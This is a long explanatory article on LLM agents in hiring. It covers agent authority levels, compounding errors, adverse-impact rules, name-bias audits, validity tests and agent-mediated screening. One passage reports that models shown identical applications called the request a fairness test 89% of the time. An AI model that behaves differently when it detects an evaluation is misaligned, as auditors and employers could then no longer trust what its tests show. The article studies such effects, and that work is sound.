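# AI agents in human resources: what happens when language models screen, interview, rate and dismiss people

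## What an AI agent does in a personnel department

People analytics is the use of data about applicants and employees to inform decisions on hiring, pay, assignment, promotion and dismissal. For a long time, personnel analysts did this with spreadsheets, counting how many people left each department in a year or how long a vacancy stayed open. Employers then began using predictive models to estimate from past records who was likely to resign or which applicants resembled earlier hires. The newest tools are large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, including scores, judgements and instructions to other software. An LLM can read a CV, summarise an interview or draft a rejection letter, and if it has access to email and the personnel database, it can also send the letter.

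An employment decision is one that changes a person's access to a job or the terms of that job, such as rejection, hiring, discipline or dismissal. Gathering information about someone, recommending a decision and making it are separate acts. One program can now do all three in quick succession, which makes it hard to tell afterwards at which step the decision was made.

### From keyword search to agents

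Employers use AI most in recruitment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 works on recruitment technology and divides its history into five overlapping eras. Early systems searched CVs for keywords and for entries in hand-built lists of skills. Anyone could inspect the criteria, but the search missed synonyms and skills that an applicant had only implied. Job platforms such as LinkedIn then trained ranking models on what their users clicked on and applied for. From about 2018, neural networks compared the text of a CV with the text of a job advertisement. In 2023, developers began adding LLMs to these systems to extract requirements from badly written advertisements, fill in sparse CVs (at the risk of inventing details about the applicant) or reorder the top of a list. Most of the older methods stayed in use beneath the LLMs because they handle large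 volumes quickly.

The fifth era is that of agents. Zhao and Wei use the word only for a system that keeps track of the state of a case, observes the world through tools, and chooses its next step based on what it has just found. If an applicant's CV omits a required certificate, a scoring model only gives the CV a lower score, while an agent can record the gap, search the applicant's earlier correspondence and, if it finds nothing there, write to the applicant to ask. This definition excludes fixed sequences of LLM modules, however long, and pairs of LLMs that play interviewer and candidate to generate practice data, though both are often called agents.

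*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compares two ways to build such a loop at the business-software company SAP. In the first, ReAct, one model alternates between reasoning and action: it calls a tool, reads the result, and then chooses the next call. In the second, a planner maps all the steps and their dependencies in a graph before execution begins, and an executor works through it. After each response, a model chooses whether to continue, rephrase and resend the request, or stop and send the plan back for revision.

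The test simulated 208 business scenarios, with mock agents standing in for functions in personnel, finance and five other domains. Both designs did well when they had fewer than ten specialist agents to choose from. They did worse with 200, especially on the simple tasks, possibly because many agents in a long list look alike. Both designs' scores may be too high, since the measure of completeness did not penalize invented additions. Dhanyamraju and colleagues do not present either design as ready for production.

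A system's authority level is separate from its capability. The system may be allowed to observe (read files, search databases), to recommend (propose a ranking), to prepare an action (draft an email that waits for approval) or to execute it (send the email). An employer can restrict a very capable agent to observing, or let a crude keyword filter reject people on its own. Zhao and Wei record authority over employment decisions separately from this level, because an agent may execute an action, such as sending an outreach message, while a person still decides who gets the job.

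Companies can also change an agent's level of autonomy without changing the model. The job site Indeed offers a product that applies for jobs on job seekers' behalf. In 2026 Indeed paused the mode that sent applications automatically and kept the one in which the job seeker reviews each draft, which moved the product from the "execute" level back to "prepare". The company attributed the change to feedback.

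### One vacancy, from advertisement to shortlist

Suppose a hospital group advertises for a payroll specialist and 300 people apply. An agent handles the vacancy up to the interviews. The numbers are invented, but the order of work is typical.

| Step | The agent's work | Authority level | Applicants left | Who loses access to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the job description and turns it into criteria | Recommend | 300 | Nobody yet |
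| 2 | Searches and filters the applications | Recommend on paper, execute in effect | 80 | 220 people, unseen |
| 3 | Extracts evidence on each criterion | Observe | 80 | Nobody |
| 4 | Scores and compares candidates | Recommend | 20 | 60 people, if no one reads below the line |
| 5 | Writes to candidates | Prepare or execute | 20 | Nobody, unless a late reply counts against them |
| 6 | Books interviews | Execute | 8 | 12 people |
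| 7 | Prepares a shortlist with a file on each person | Recommend | 8 | Nobody; the panel then hires one and rejects seven |

The job description lists "payroll experience, ideally in a hospital". The agent has to separate the requirement from the preference, and it can easily treat hospital experience as required too. This mistake hasn't harmed any applicant yet, but every later step will apply it to all 300. A recruiter who has ten minutes to check the agent's work should therefore check the criteria at this point, when the check is most useful.

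Most people drop out at the search. Zhao and Wei describe the process as a chain of sets in which the system retrieves a pool *R* of at most *K* people, filters it down to *F*, and orders *F* into a list *L*. Since *F* lies inside *R*, and *L* contains only members of *F*, no later step can bring back someone the search missed. The search can miss people for trivial reasons, such as a misread scanned CV or a failure to connect the job title "remuneration officer" with payroll. Filters can also lose people, for example when a system treats a blank answer about the right to work as a no, when it should mark it as unknown.

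If the agent recommends 80 files and no person ever opens the other 220, it has in effect rejected those 220 applicants. This is true even if the step is logged as a recommendation and the recruiter sincerely believes that nobody has been rejected yet. The applicants get a standard email some weeks later, or hear nothing.

In the third step, the agent checks the 80 remaining files against each criterion. Zhao and Wei recommend that it mark each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown, with a pointer to the relevant passage in the CV. The pointer matters because a model can fill in every field of a form in the right format and still get the content wrong. As evidence, they cite ResumeBench, a 2025 test of 24 LLMs on 2,500 synthetic CVs in five languages.

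The agent can score candidates by grading each file alone, comparing candidates in pairs, or ranking a whole list at once. Grading each file alone takes little computation, but a 7 for one candidate may not mean the same as a 7 for another. When the agent ranks a whole list, the order of the files in the input may affect the result. All three methods produce a ranking even when the evidence cannot separate two people, unless the designers let the agent report a tie or ask for more information. As with the search, a cutoff after the twentieth candidate is only a recommendation if somebody also looks at the candidates below it.

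The difference between preparing an action and executing it is easiest to see in messages to candidates. A draft that asks for a missing certificate does no harm if a recruiter stops it, but a rejection sent in error is much harder to take back. Booking interviews can also involve selection, because whoever allots eight slots among twenty candidates turns twelve people away. Some employers could have an agent conduct the interviews too. In one large field experiment, an AI voice agent did this, while recruiters decided whom to hire.

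At the end, the panel meets eight people and hires one, so officially a human made the hiring decision. But the panel made only seven of the 299 rejections. The other 292 happened in steps 2, 4 and 6, and a person took part in them only if someone with the power to change the result looked at the files the agent had set aside.

### Errors along the chain

When an AI agent works through many steps, each step must be very reliable. If it takes five successive steps on an applicant's file, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In 300 such files, about 68 would contain at least one mistake. For all five steps to be right in 95% of files, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

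The five steps probably don't fail independently. If they always failed on different files, only 75% of the files would come through without a mistake; if they always failed on the same ones, 95% would. A single model that does all five steps may well make mistakes on the same unusual CVs each time, which would move the total towards 95% but concentrate the mistakes on one group of applicants, such as people with foreign qualifications or interrupted careers. Mistakes also vary in seriousness, from a wrong phone number, which is a nuisance, to a missed licence, which ends the application.

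The easiest quality to check is consistency, which means that a system gives the same judgement when the same case is run again or reworded. Zhao and Wei cite a 2022 audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial systems that predicted personality from material on 94 people. The results changed materially with the file format, the source of the text, the presence of an embedded web address, or the passage of time. An employer can easily run a similar test by submitting the same 300 applications twice, in a different order, and counting how many applicants move above or below the cutoff. Zhao and Wei would also check whether a candidate's rank changes when unrelated candidates join the pool.

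A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well a selection method measures or predicts what matters for the job, and under US federal guidelines, employers can support it with three kinds of evidence. For the payroll post, criterion-related evidence would show that people with higher scores later make fewer errors in the pay run. Content evidence would show that the test is a fair sample of the work, for instance because applicants correct a faulty pay run. Construct evidence would show that the method measures a trait that matters for success in the post, such as accuracy with figures.

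Criterion-related evidence is the hardest of these to collect, because the hospital learns how its one new employee performs but not how the other 299 would have done. So developers tend to use measures that are easier to count. Zhao and Wei describe a talent-search system that, in a live test, raised by 17.29% the rate at which recruiters' clicks led to further action. That is good evidence about recruiters' behaviour on the platform but very little evidence about the quality of the hires. Past applications are no better a guide to suitability, because a person who never applied may have been unsuited to the job or may never have seen the advertisement. Agreement with recruiters has a further weakness, since recruiters disagree among themselves.

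Buyers cannot leave this work to the seller. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the US Labor Department office that checks federal contractors, warned in *Employee Selection Procedures* that a seller's claim that its test is "validated" is not acceptable evidence.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the agent passes 60 men and 42 women to the next stage. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage, is 60% for men and 42% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70.

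The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The agent's ratio in the example is below this threshold.

The ratio is a prompt to look closer, and the guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions. A low ratio may be due to chance when there are few applicants. If 30 of 50 men and 21 of 50 women pass, the ratio is again 0.70, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the agent treated both groups alike. With 100 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, the figure is about 1%. Conversely, a ratio of 0.85 can still amount to adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, as it may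 be on a platform with thousands of applicants. The ratio also doesn't show whether the gap arose from a biased model or, for example, from a recruitment drive that brought in many women with less experience. These guidelines don't cover age or disability.

Agents that work in stages can satisfy the four-fifths rule at every stage and still fail it overall. If women pass at 90% of the men's rate at each of three successive stages, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. The EEOC therefore starts with the whole process and examines the individual stages if the overall result shows an impact. This approach can miss an early stage that rejects women disproportionately if a later stage favors them enough to balance the total. The agencies would usually leave such a process alone, even though the later stage does not help the women already rejected.

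In law, such figures are used in claims of disparate impact, the theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without adequate job-related justification. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent to discriminate. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer needs evidence of validity for that proof.

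In July 2026 the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November, to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Disparate impact liability is written into statute and would remain. But employers would lose the officially approved method of defending a selection procedure, and some certainty about what a court will accept.

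### What vendors sell and what employers use

According to their vendors, existing products can already do most of the work of filling the payroll vacancy. Zhao and Wei found that Indeed describes AI support for candidate summaries, sourcing and outreach. The Chinese company Tongdao Liepin reports agents that take a recruiter's requirements, search for candidates, communicate with them and support interviews. Dhanyamraju and colleagues note that SAP reports more than 200 specialised agents across all kinds of business processes.

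Although such statements are good evidence of what companies offer, they are poor evidence of how well the products work, because the companies choose which figures to publish and often leave out the denominators. Outside inspection is less favourable. The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited providers of recruitment AI in 2024 and issued almost 300 recommendations. The problems that Zhao and Wei list from the audit include filters on protected characteristics and software that inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity.

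The most detailed figures on use come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, an American association of personnel professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% reported AI in their personnel function and 27% in recruiting. The share with AI in personnel work was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. The most common uses were routine tasks, such as parsing CVs and scheduling interviews. More than half (56%) did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

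SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and it did not weight the answers, so these numbers describe its panel better than they describe American employers. They also count every kind of AI, from CV parsers to chatbots, so 39% is at best an upper limit for agents as of late 2025, and the true share was presumably well below it. Recruiting News Network's *Beyond the Buzz* reports a similar finding from Sapient Insights Group, that just over a third of organisations used AI in formal personnel processes, after use grew by a factor of 1.5 between 2023 and 2025.

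Vendors' surveys sound more enthusiastic, partly because vendors ask different questions. The recruiting-software company Avature found that 88% of the talent-acquisition organisations in its 2026 survey expected to invest more in AI, according to Chain Store Age's *Survey*, but 51% were still exploring or piloting it and only 9% said they had strong expertise across the organisation. Another vendor's survey, Fuel50's *35+ AI in HR statistics in 2026* (2026), found that 48% of more than 250 senior personnel leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees were exploring or piloting AI in skills and career processes. These figures don't establish how widely AI is used, because organisations that plan to spend more may not be using it yet and pilots may not involve real applicants.

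Long-term measurements of how these systems are used are rare. One case in Zhao and Wei's review is Jobindex, a job site whose system suggests candidates to recruiters. Researchers followed it for 17 months, across 41,390 jobs, and recorded whether recruiters used the suggestions and completed their tasks. They did not establish how the people hired performed in the long run.

### The evidence for letting a system decide

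None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded establishes that final authority over employment decisions can safely be automated. This is partly because few of the systems carry out actions. Three only observe, 27 recommend, eight prepare an action and two execute one. One of those two chats with potential applicants to obtain their contact details. The other is the voice interviewer, and people made the hiring decisions in that case. The finding therefore reflects a shortage of tests at least as much as any record of failure, and the review does not prove that automated decisions are worse than human ones. But an employer who lets an agent decide cannot cite these works for support.

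Zhao and Wei state most of the review's limits. They chose works to illustrate different kinds of system and stopped searching when new sources seemed to repeat what they had, so their counts do not show how common anything is in the field. No second person coded the works independently. They used generative AI to help with the search and the provisional coding, and they checked claims against the source documents. The main search ended on 23 July 2026, with a targeted update to 2 September, and later work in this field could change the findings. None of the works they reviewed directly evaluated privacy, and none tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

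The review's largest gap is that it covers the management of existing staff only where it affects recruitment, so it offers little guidance on ratings, rotas or dismissals. Yet an AI agent in at least one shop has already hired staff and dismissed them.

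## Experiments in which language models judge job applicants

Screening removes more applicants than any later step, and researchers can test it easily because they can have an LLM judge as many invented applicants as they like. Most of these tests copy correspondence audits of human employers, in which researchers write an application, make copies that differ in one feature, usually the name, and compare how often each version passes screening. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous with a study published in 2004, in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or White names.

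A recruiter who receives the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so studies of human recruiters have to compare responses across many employers. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), for example, audited 9,220 US job openings, some of which received no application with a Black-sounding name while others received several. Researchers can show an LLM both versions for the same job, because it need not remember earlier requests, and count the cases where the name alone changed its answer.

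Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 real US job advertisements. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names suggested that one was Black and the other White. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. It gave both the same answer in about 94% of the pairs. In 953 pairs only the White-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did, so White-named applicants got a yes 2.12 percentage points more often. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided roughly in half, and the actual split is far too uneven to be chance.

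### Recovering a model's implicit weights

An audit of one feature doesn't show how much that feature matters compared with experience or price. Researchers estimate this by varying many features independently and using the scores to calculate how much each one matters. Suppose a model gives each of four versions of one file a score out of 10 (the numbers are invented).

| | Five years' experience | One year's experience |
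|---|---|---|
| Name A | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Name B | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Averaged over both names, the extra experience adds 7.95 − 5.75 = 2.2 points. Averaged over both levels of experience, name A adds 7.0 − 6.7 = 0.3 points compared with name B. These are the model's implicit weights, which nobody specified but which describe how it scores applicants. Inexperience lowers the score by 2.0 points for name A and 2.4 for name B, a difference that the averages don't show and that statisticians call an interaction.

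Linear regression can do the same with more features. It models the score as a starting value plus a weight for each feature, with an error term for what the weights don't explain. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that uses this model. They invented 10,800 web developers, one for every combination of their chosen features, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. For each of the 172,800 pairs, the model estimated the chance of a hire on a 10-point scale.

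Too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform by 1.2, a distant technical skill by 0.7, and a preference for remote work on an on-site project by 0.5. A developer with enough experience but a distant skill and no record would thus lose about 1.9 points. A weighted sum of this kind accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. It also showed that the model marked developers down for charging more than the client's budget and also for charging less, which clients may not want. In some cases the model commented that a low rate might indicate limited experience.

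A female or Arabic-sounding name changed the average score by at most 0.002 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Names had larger effects in combination with other applicant characteristics. Compared with men with European names, men with Arabic names lost about 0.07 points less for inexperience and 0.07 more for having no platform record. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that an audit should look beyond average gaps, which seems right. But their summary, that minority candidates are penalized more for weak signals, fits only some of their figures. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so effects of this size would rarely change a decision except between nearly equal candidates.

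### What newer models do with names

Most name-bias studies from before 2025 tested systems that employers have less and less reason to use. The best-known early case predates LLMs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts how an Amazon ranking model learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", which became public in 2018. Audits of the first widely used LLMs also found gaps, often in favour of White applicants, but their results on gender conflicted.

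Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. It was also the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 13 models released since 2024, four showed no significant racial gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model tested, so the results can't establish how that whole generation behaved. The newer models, however, come from eight companies, and all their significant gaps favoured Black names or women.

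The most careful test of recent models found even less bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking them to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. The applicants' names suggested different races and genders. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the rankings. They measured an added gap of half a rank almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of a tenth of a rank. The study is therefore stronger evidence against large effects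 of names than against small ones, and it used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) compares three models, one of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. After confirming that the models could tell strong candidates from weak ones, the audit tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models favoured applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from the way the résumés were built, and a modest effect remained only under a casual prompt. Unlike the commercial models, the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

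*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found a similar pattern in six open-weight models, where explicit demographic labels drove most of the bias. This result doesn't show that open weights cause the bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer and mostly much larger open-weight models on Indian surnames and found no significant difference overall between surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames.

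The same résumé could still get very different scores under different names. After Roy and colleagues removed two qualifications from a software résumé, one model scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although it had scored the full version 85 under both names. The researchers selected such examples afterwards, and the differences ran in both directions, so they look more like erratic scoring than bias against a group.

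### Why the results disagree

Other experiments from the same two years found clear preferences, some for women and some for men. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks the researchers gave the models.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose it more often than the man's. When the same models scored each CV alone, the difference between men and women was negligible. In the paired test, men were selected 0.76 times as often as women, which is below the four-fifths threshold, while the separate scores would raise little concern. A model forced to choose between two equal candidates has to rely on something irrelevant,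 so a preference too small to change a score can decide the choice. Vohra and Ravikiran, who let their models declare ties, found no such preference in rankings.

The order in which résumés are presented can matter more than the names on them. The models Rozado tested picked the first résumé 63.5% of the time. Those tested by Roy and colleagues favored the second, and two of the four chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Employers can't correct for this with a fixed rule because the favored position depends on the model, but they can run each comparison in both orders and treat it as a tie if the choice changes.

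Salary estimates show a different pattern from shortlisting. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 résumés into 29,808 versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, but those versions also described men in words such as "decisive" and women in words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. The wording therefore accounted for part of the gap, and the assigned role also affected it.

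Résumés without names can still reveal an applicant's ethnicity. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women, which made 4,100 files in all. The 18 models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages. The success rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by six to seven percentage points on average, with Chinese men usually at the top and Malay and Indian applicants near the bottom. Hobbies such as a robotics club might indicate ability, so Tan and colleagues also ran a check in which only the stated language differed, for jobs that required no particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models tested.

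Results also vary by type of job. The models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly in professions that employ more women. Hoffmann and colleagues found no average penalty for female web developers but a significant one for women who write text for search engines. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi used 332,044 Indian job advertisements and found that most models favoured men, especially for better-paid work (reported by eWeek, 2025). According to The Register (2025), these were six small open models with around seven to nine billion parameters each, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial models.

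Realistic context in a prompt can reveal bias that a simpler test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), such context made all four tested models biased, by up to 11% in favour of interviewing Black candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran, however, at first seemed to find that rephrasing a prompt made the models biased against Black applicants, but the two groups had received different applications, and the effect disappeared when they compared similar ones.

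A plausible reason for the shift since 2023 is that developers adjust models after their initial training to avoid prejudiced answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that these adjustments at first overcorrected, favouring Black and female applicants, and later brought models closer to neutral. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* also raises the possibility of overcorrection. This remains a hypothesis, because these audits compare finished models and don't test what happened in training. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* reports that recent models are less biased over gender and race but still biased over educational background.

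Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equal every time. This may not have been because they recognised the test, since they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. The result can't show whether the models would otherwise have had a preference. When the researchers hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and this disguised version is the better guide to ordinary use.

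Audits disagree on which model is fairest, which is unsurprising given how many factors influence the result. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit methods to ten leading models. The methods agreed on a ranking more than chance would predict only for age, and even that agreement disappeared in a stricter check. Employers therefore can't choose a model from a fairness ranking alone. They have to test it with their own prompts, jobs and output format.

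### Models that hardly reject anyone

Pass rates will be equal if a model passes every applicant. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave a personality questionnaire for software engineers to 12 LLMs and two human volunteers, then asked nine models to act as personnel managers and judge completed questionnaires. No model rated any candidate "Not Recommended". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended everyone. The other seven gave "Recommended with Reservations" to the candidate whose answers matched the company's own answer key.

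This study is small, with one questionnaire and one run per model. It also doesn't show that anybody deserved to be rejected, because a sensible personnel manager might disagree with the answer key. The key's preferred answers are near-total agreement with statements about deadlines but only 3 out of 9 for "I am in control of my own future". GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave different people the same verdict, which counts against them whatever one thinks of the key.

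Roy and colleagues found the same weakness in a better-controlled test. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones. Across the 210 résumés, yes-or-no answers often stayed the same when the qualifications changed. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version every time, including the one that lacked three required qualifications, even though its average score for that version fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100.

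The score cutoff that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no decisions differed between models. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the other models, so an employer that switches models but keeps its old cutoff may unintentionally change who gets through. A checklist of qualifications is easier for a person to verify, but when Roy and colleagues removed three requirements, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

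A model that shortlists every applicant has a selection ratio of exactly 1.0 and passes the four-fifths test, as would a lottery. Auditors who test only for bias therefore can't tell either one from a good recruiter.

### Fairness is not validity

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, measure fairness and validity separately. To test validity, they used pairs of applicants in which one had every relevant qualification the other had and at least one more, so that the right answer was undisputed. Nine models chose between the two applicants or declared a tie. For five of those models, the table shows the share of pairs in which each model chose the better-qualified applicant. Where there are two figures, they come from résumés written by two different LLMs.

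| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The newer models in the table make few mistakes when the difference between applicants is large. The first column matters most for a popular vacancy, where many applicants near the cutoff differ only slightly. In most of the errors, the model declared a tie when one applicant was stronger, which a recruiter can resolve. The model chose the weaker applicant in only a few. When the models judged real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points.

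Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed in race or gender. Most models chose one applicant in more than 10% of these pairs, when they should have declared a tie. When the models had to choose, they selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model that is good at identifying the better applicant can therefore still favour one group when applicants are equally qualified.

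A valid screening method can still be inconsistent. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small LLMs on résumés with changed wording but unchanged competence. The best LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, judged competence better than keyword matching did. But the LLMs changed their verdicts much more often than two keyword methods, which did so in only 4% and 5% of cases. This sensitivity matters more when applicants use AI to polish their wording.

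These experiments don't show who would do the job well, because the applicants are invented or anonymous and none of them ever started work. Castleman and colleagues note that earlier studies of accuracy compared models with human ratings or with an employer's past hires. Both standards include any mistakes the humans made. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, which used past hires, has a further problem because it comes from the recruiting-software company Eightfold and compares general-purpose LLMs with the company's own product.

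Few studies, if any, compare an LLM's screening scores with later job performance, and none of the experiments described here does. Rejected applicants have no performance data, so a convincing study would need employers to hire some people with low scores as well. Employers have good reason not to hire people they expect to perform poorly, though a trial with a few borderline candidates would cost less.

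### Human recruiters and the shared model

A fair assessment of a biased model compares it with the people it would replace, who also discriminate. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Another review they cite found discrimination against older and disabled applicants at least as severe. In the largest recent US experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, or 1.6 points less often in comparisons within the same employer.

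The same gap in percentage points is a larger relative disadvantage when fewer applicants pass. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, about 6.5% of Black-named applicants and 9.7% of White-named applicants received a reply, a ratio of 0.67. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested shortlisted 56% of applicants, and at that rate a three-point gap would give a ratio of about 0.95. On names alone, the newest models therefore do better than human employers have done. But the human figures come from real vacancies, while the models judged test files in isolation. Hoffmann and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that would give recruiters the same files as the model and reward honest ratings by recommending real candidates who match the recruiters' expressed preferences.

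The case for using a model is that an employer can measure its bias and then reduce it. No recruiter will read 24,024 pairs of nearly identical applications, and a bias course may not change what recruiters do next month. An employer can test a model on that many pairs and test it again after every adjustment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a correction inside the models, rather than in their instructions, minimized the bias that realistic context had brought out in all four. But an employer that rents a closed model usually can't make such a correction itself and has to rely on the developer.

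The main reply is that many employers may use the same model. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten follow one model that gives the same result every time, the chance is 20%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten.

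Real labour markets lie between these extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices too, as the experiments in 30 countries suggest, so their mistakes were never independent. Two employers with the same model may also use different prompts, criteria and cutoffs, which can change a verdict. But choosing different models may help less than one would hope. Tan and colleagues measured how far their 18 models agreed on the order of the eight demographic groups, and got values from 0.42 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Castleman and colleagues found cases in which more than half of their models made the same mistake.

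These figures show that models share tendencies, but they do not measure how often real employers reject the same person for the same bad reason. To measure that, researchers would need to follow applicants across companies that disclose which model they use. The vendor of a shared system could check this more easily because it sees applications to many employers, and it could correct the problem for all of them at once.

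## Screening when applicants use AI too

In the experiments described so far, only the employer had a model. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that most job seekers now use AI to prepare their applications. Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of such tools. An employer with more applications than anyone can read has another reason to let a model sort them, and that model then often judges text that another model wrote.

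Applicants could go further and let an agent argue their case. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared this arrangement with a single call to a model. Their experiment is separate from the test of names by Gao, Jiang and Yan.

### An employer's agent questions an applicant's agent

Gao and Jiang took 200 job advertisements from LinkedIn and had GPT-5.5 write three résumés for each. Strong résumés covered at least 80% of the required skills, borderline ones covered about 60%, and weak ones described someone in a different line of work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then screened the 600 pairs of résumé and job in two ways.

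In the single-call procedure, the model reads both documents together, lists the requirements and looks for evidence of each. It gives one score from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's, and the application passes if the two scores average at least 0.75.

The two-agent procedure first rejects any application whose résumé lists fewer than 10% of the required skills, a check that needs no model. This removed 203 of the 600 applications, and all but nine of those were weak. For the rest, the employer's agent is given only the advertisement and the applicant's agent only the résumé, so they can share information only by sending messages.

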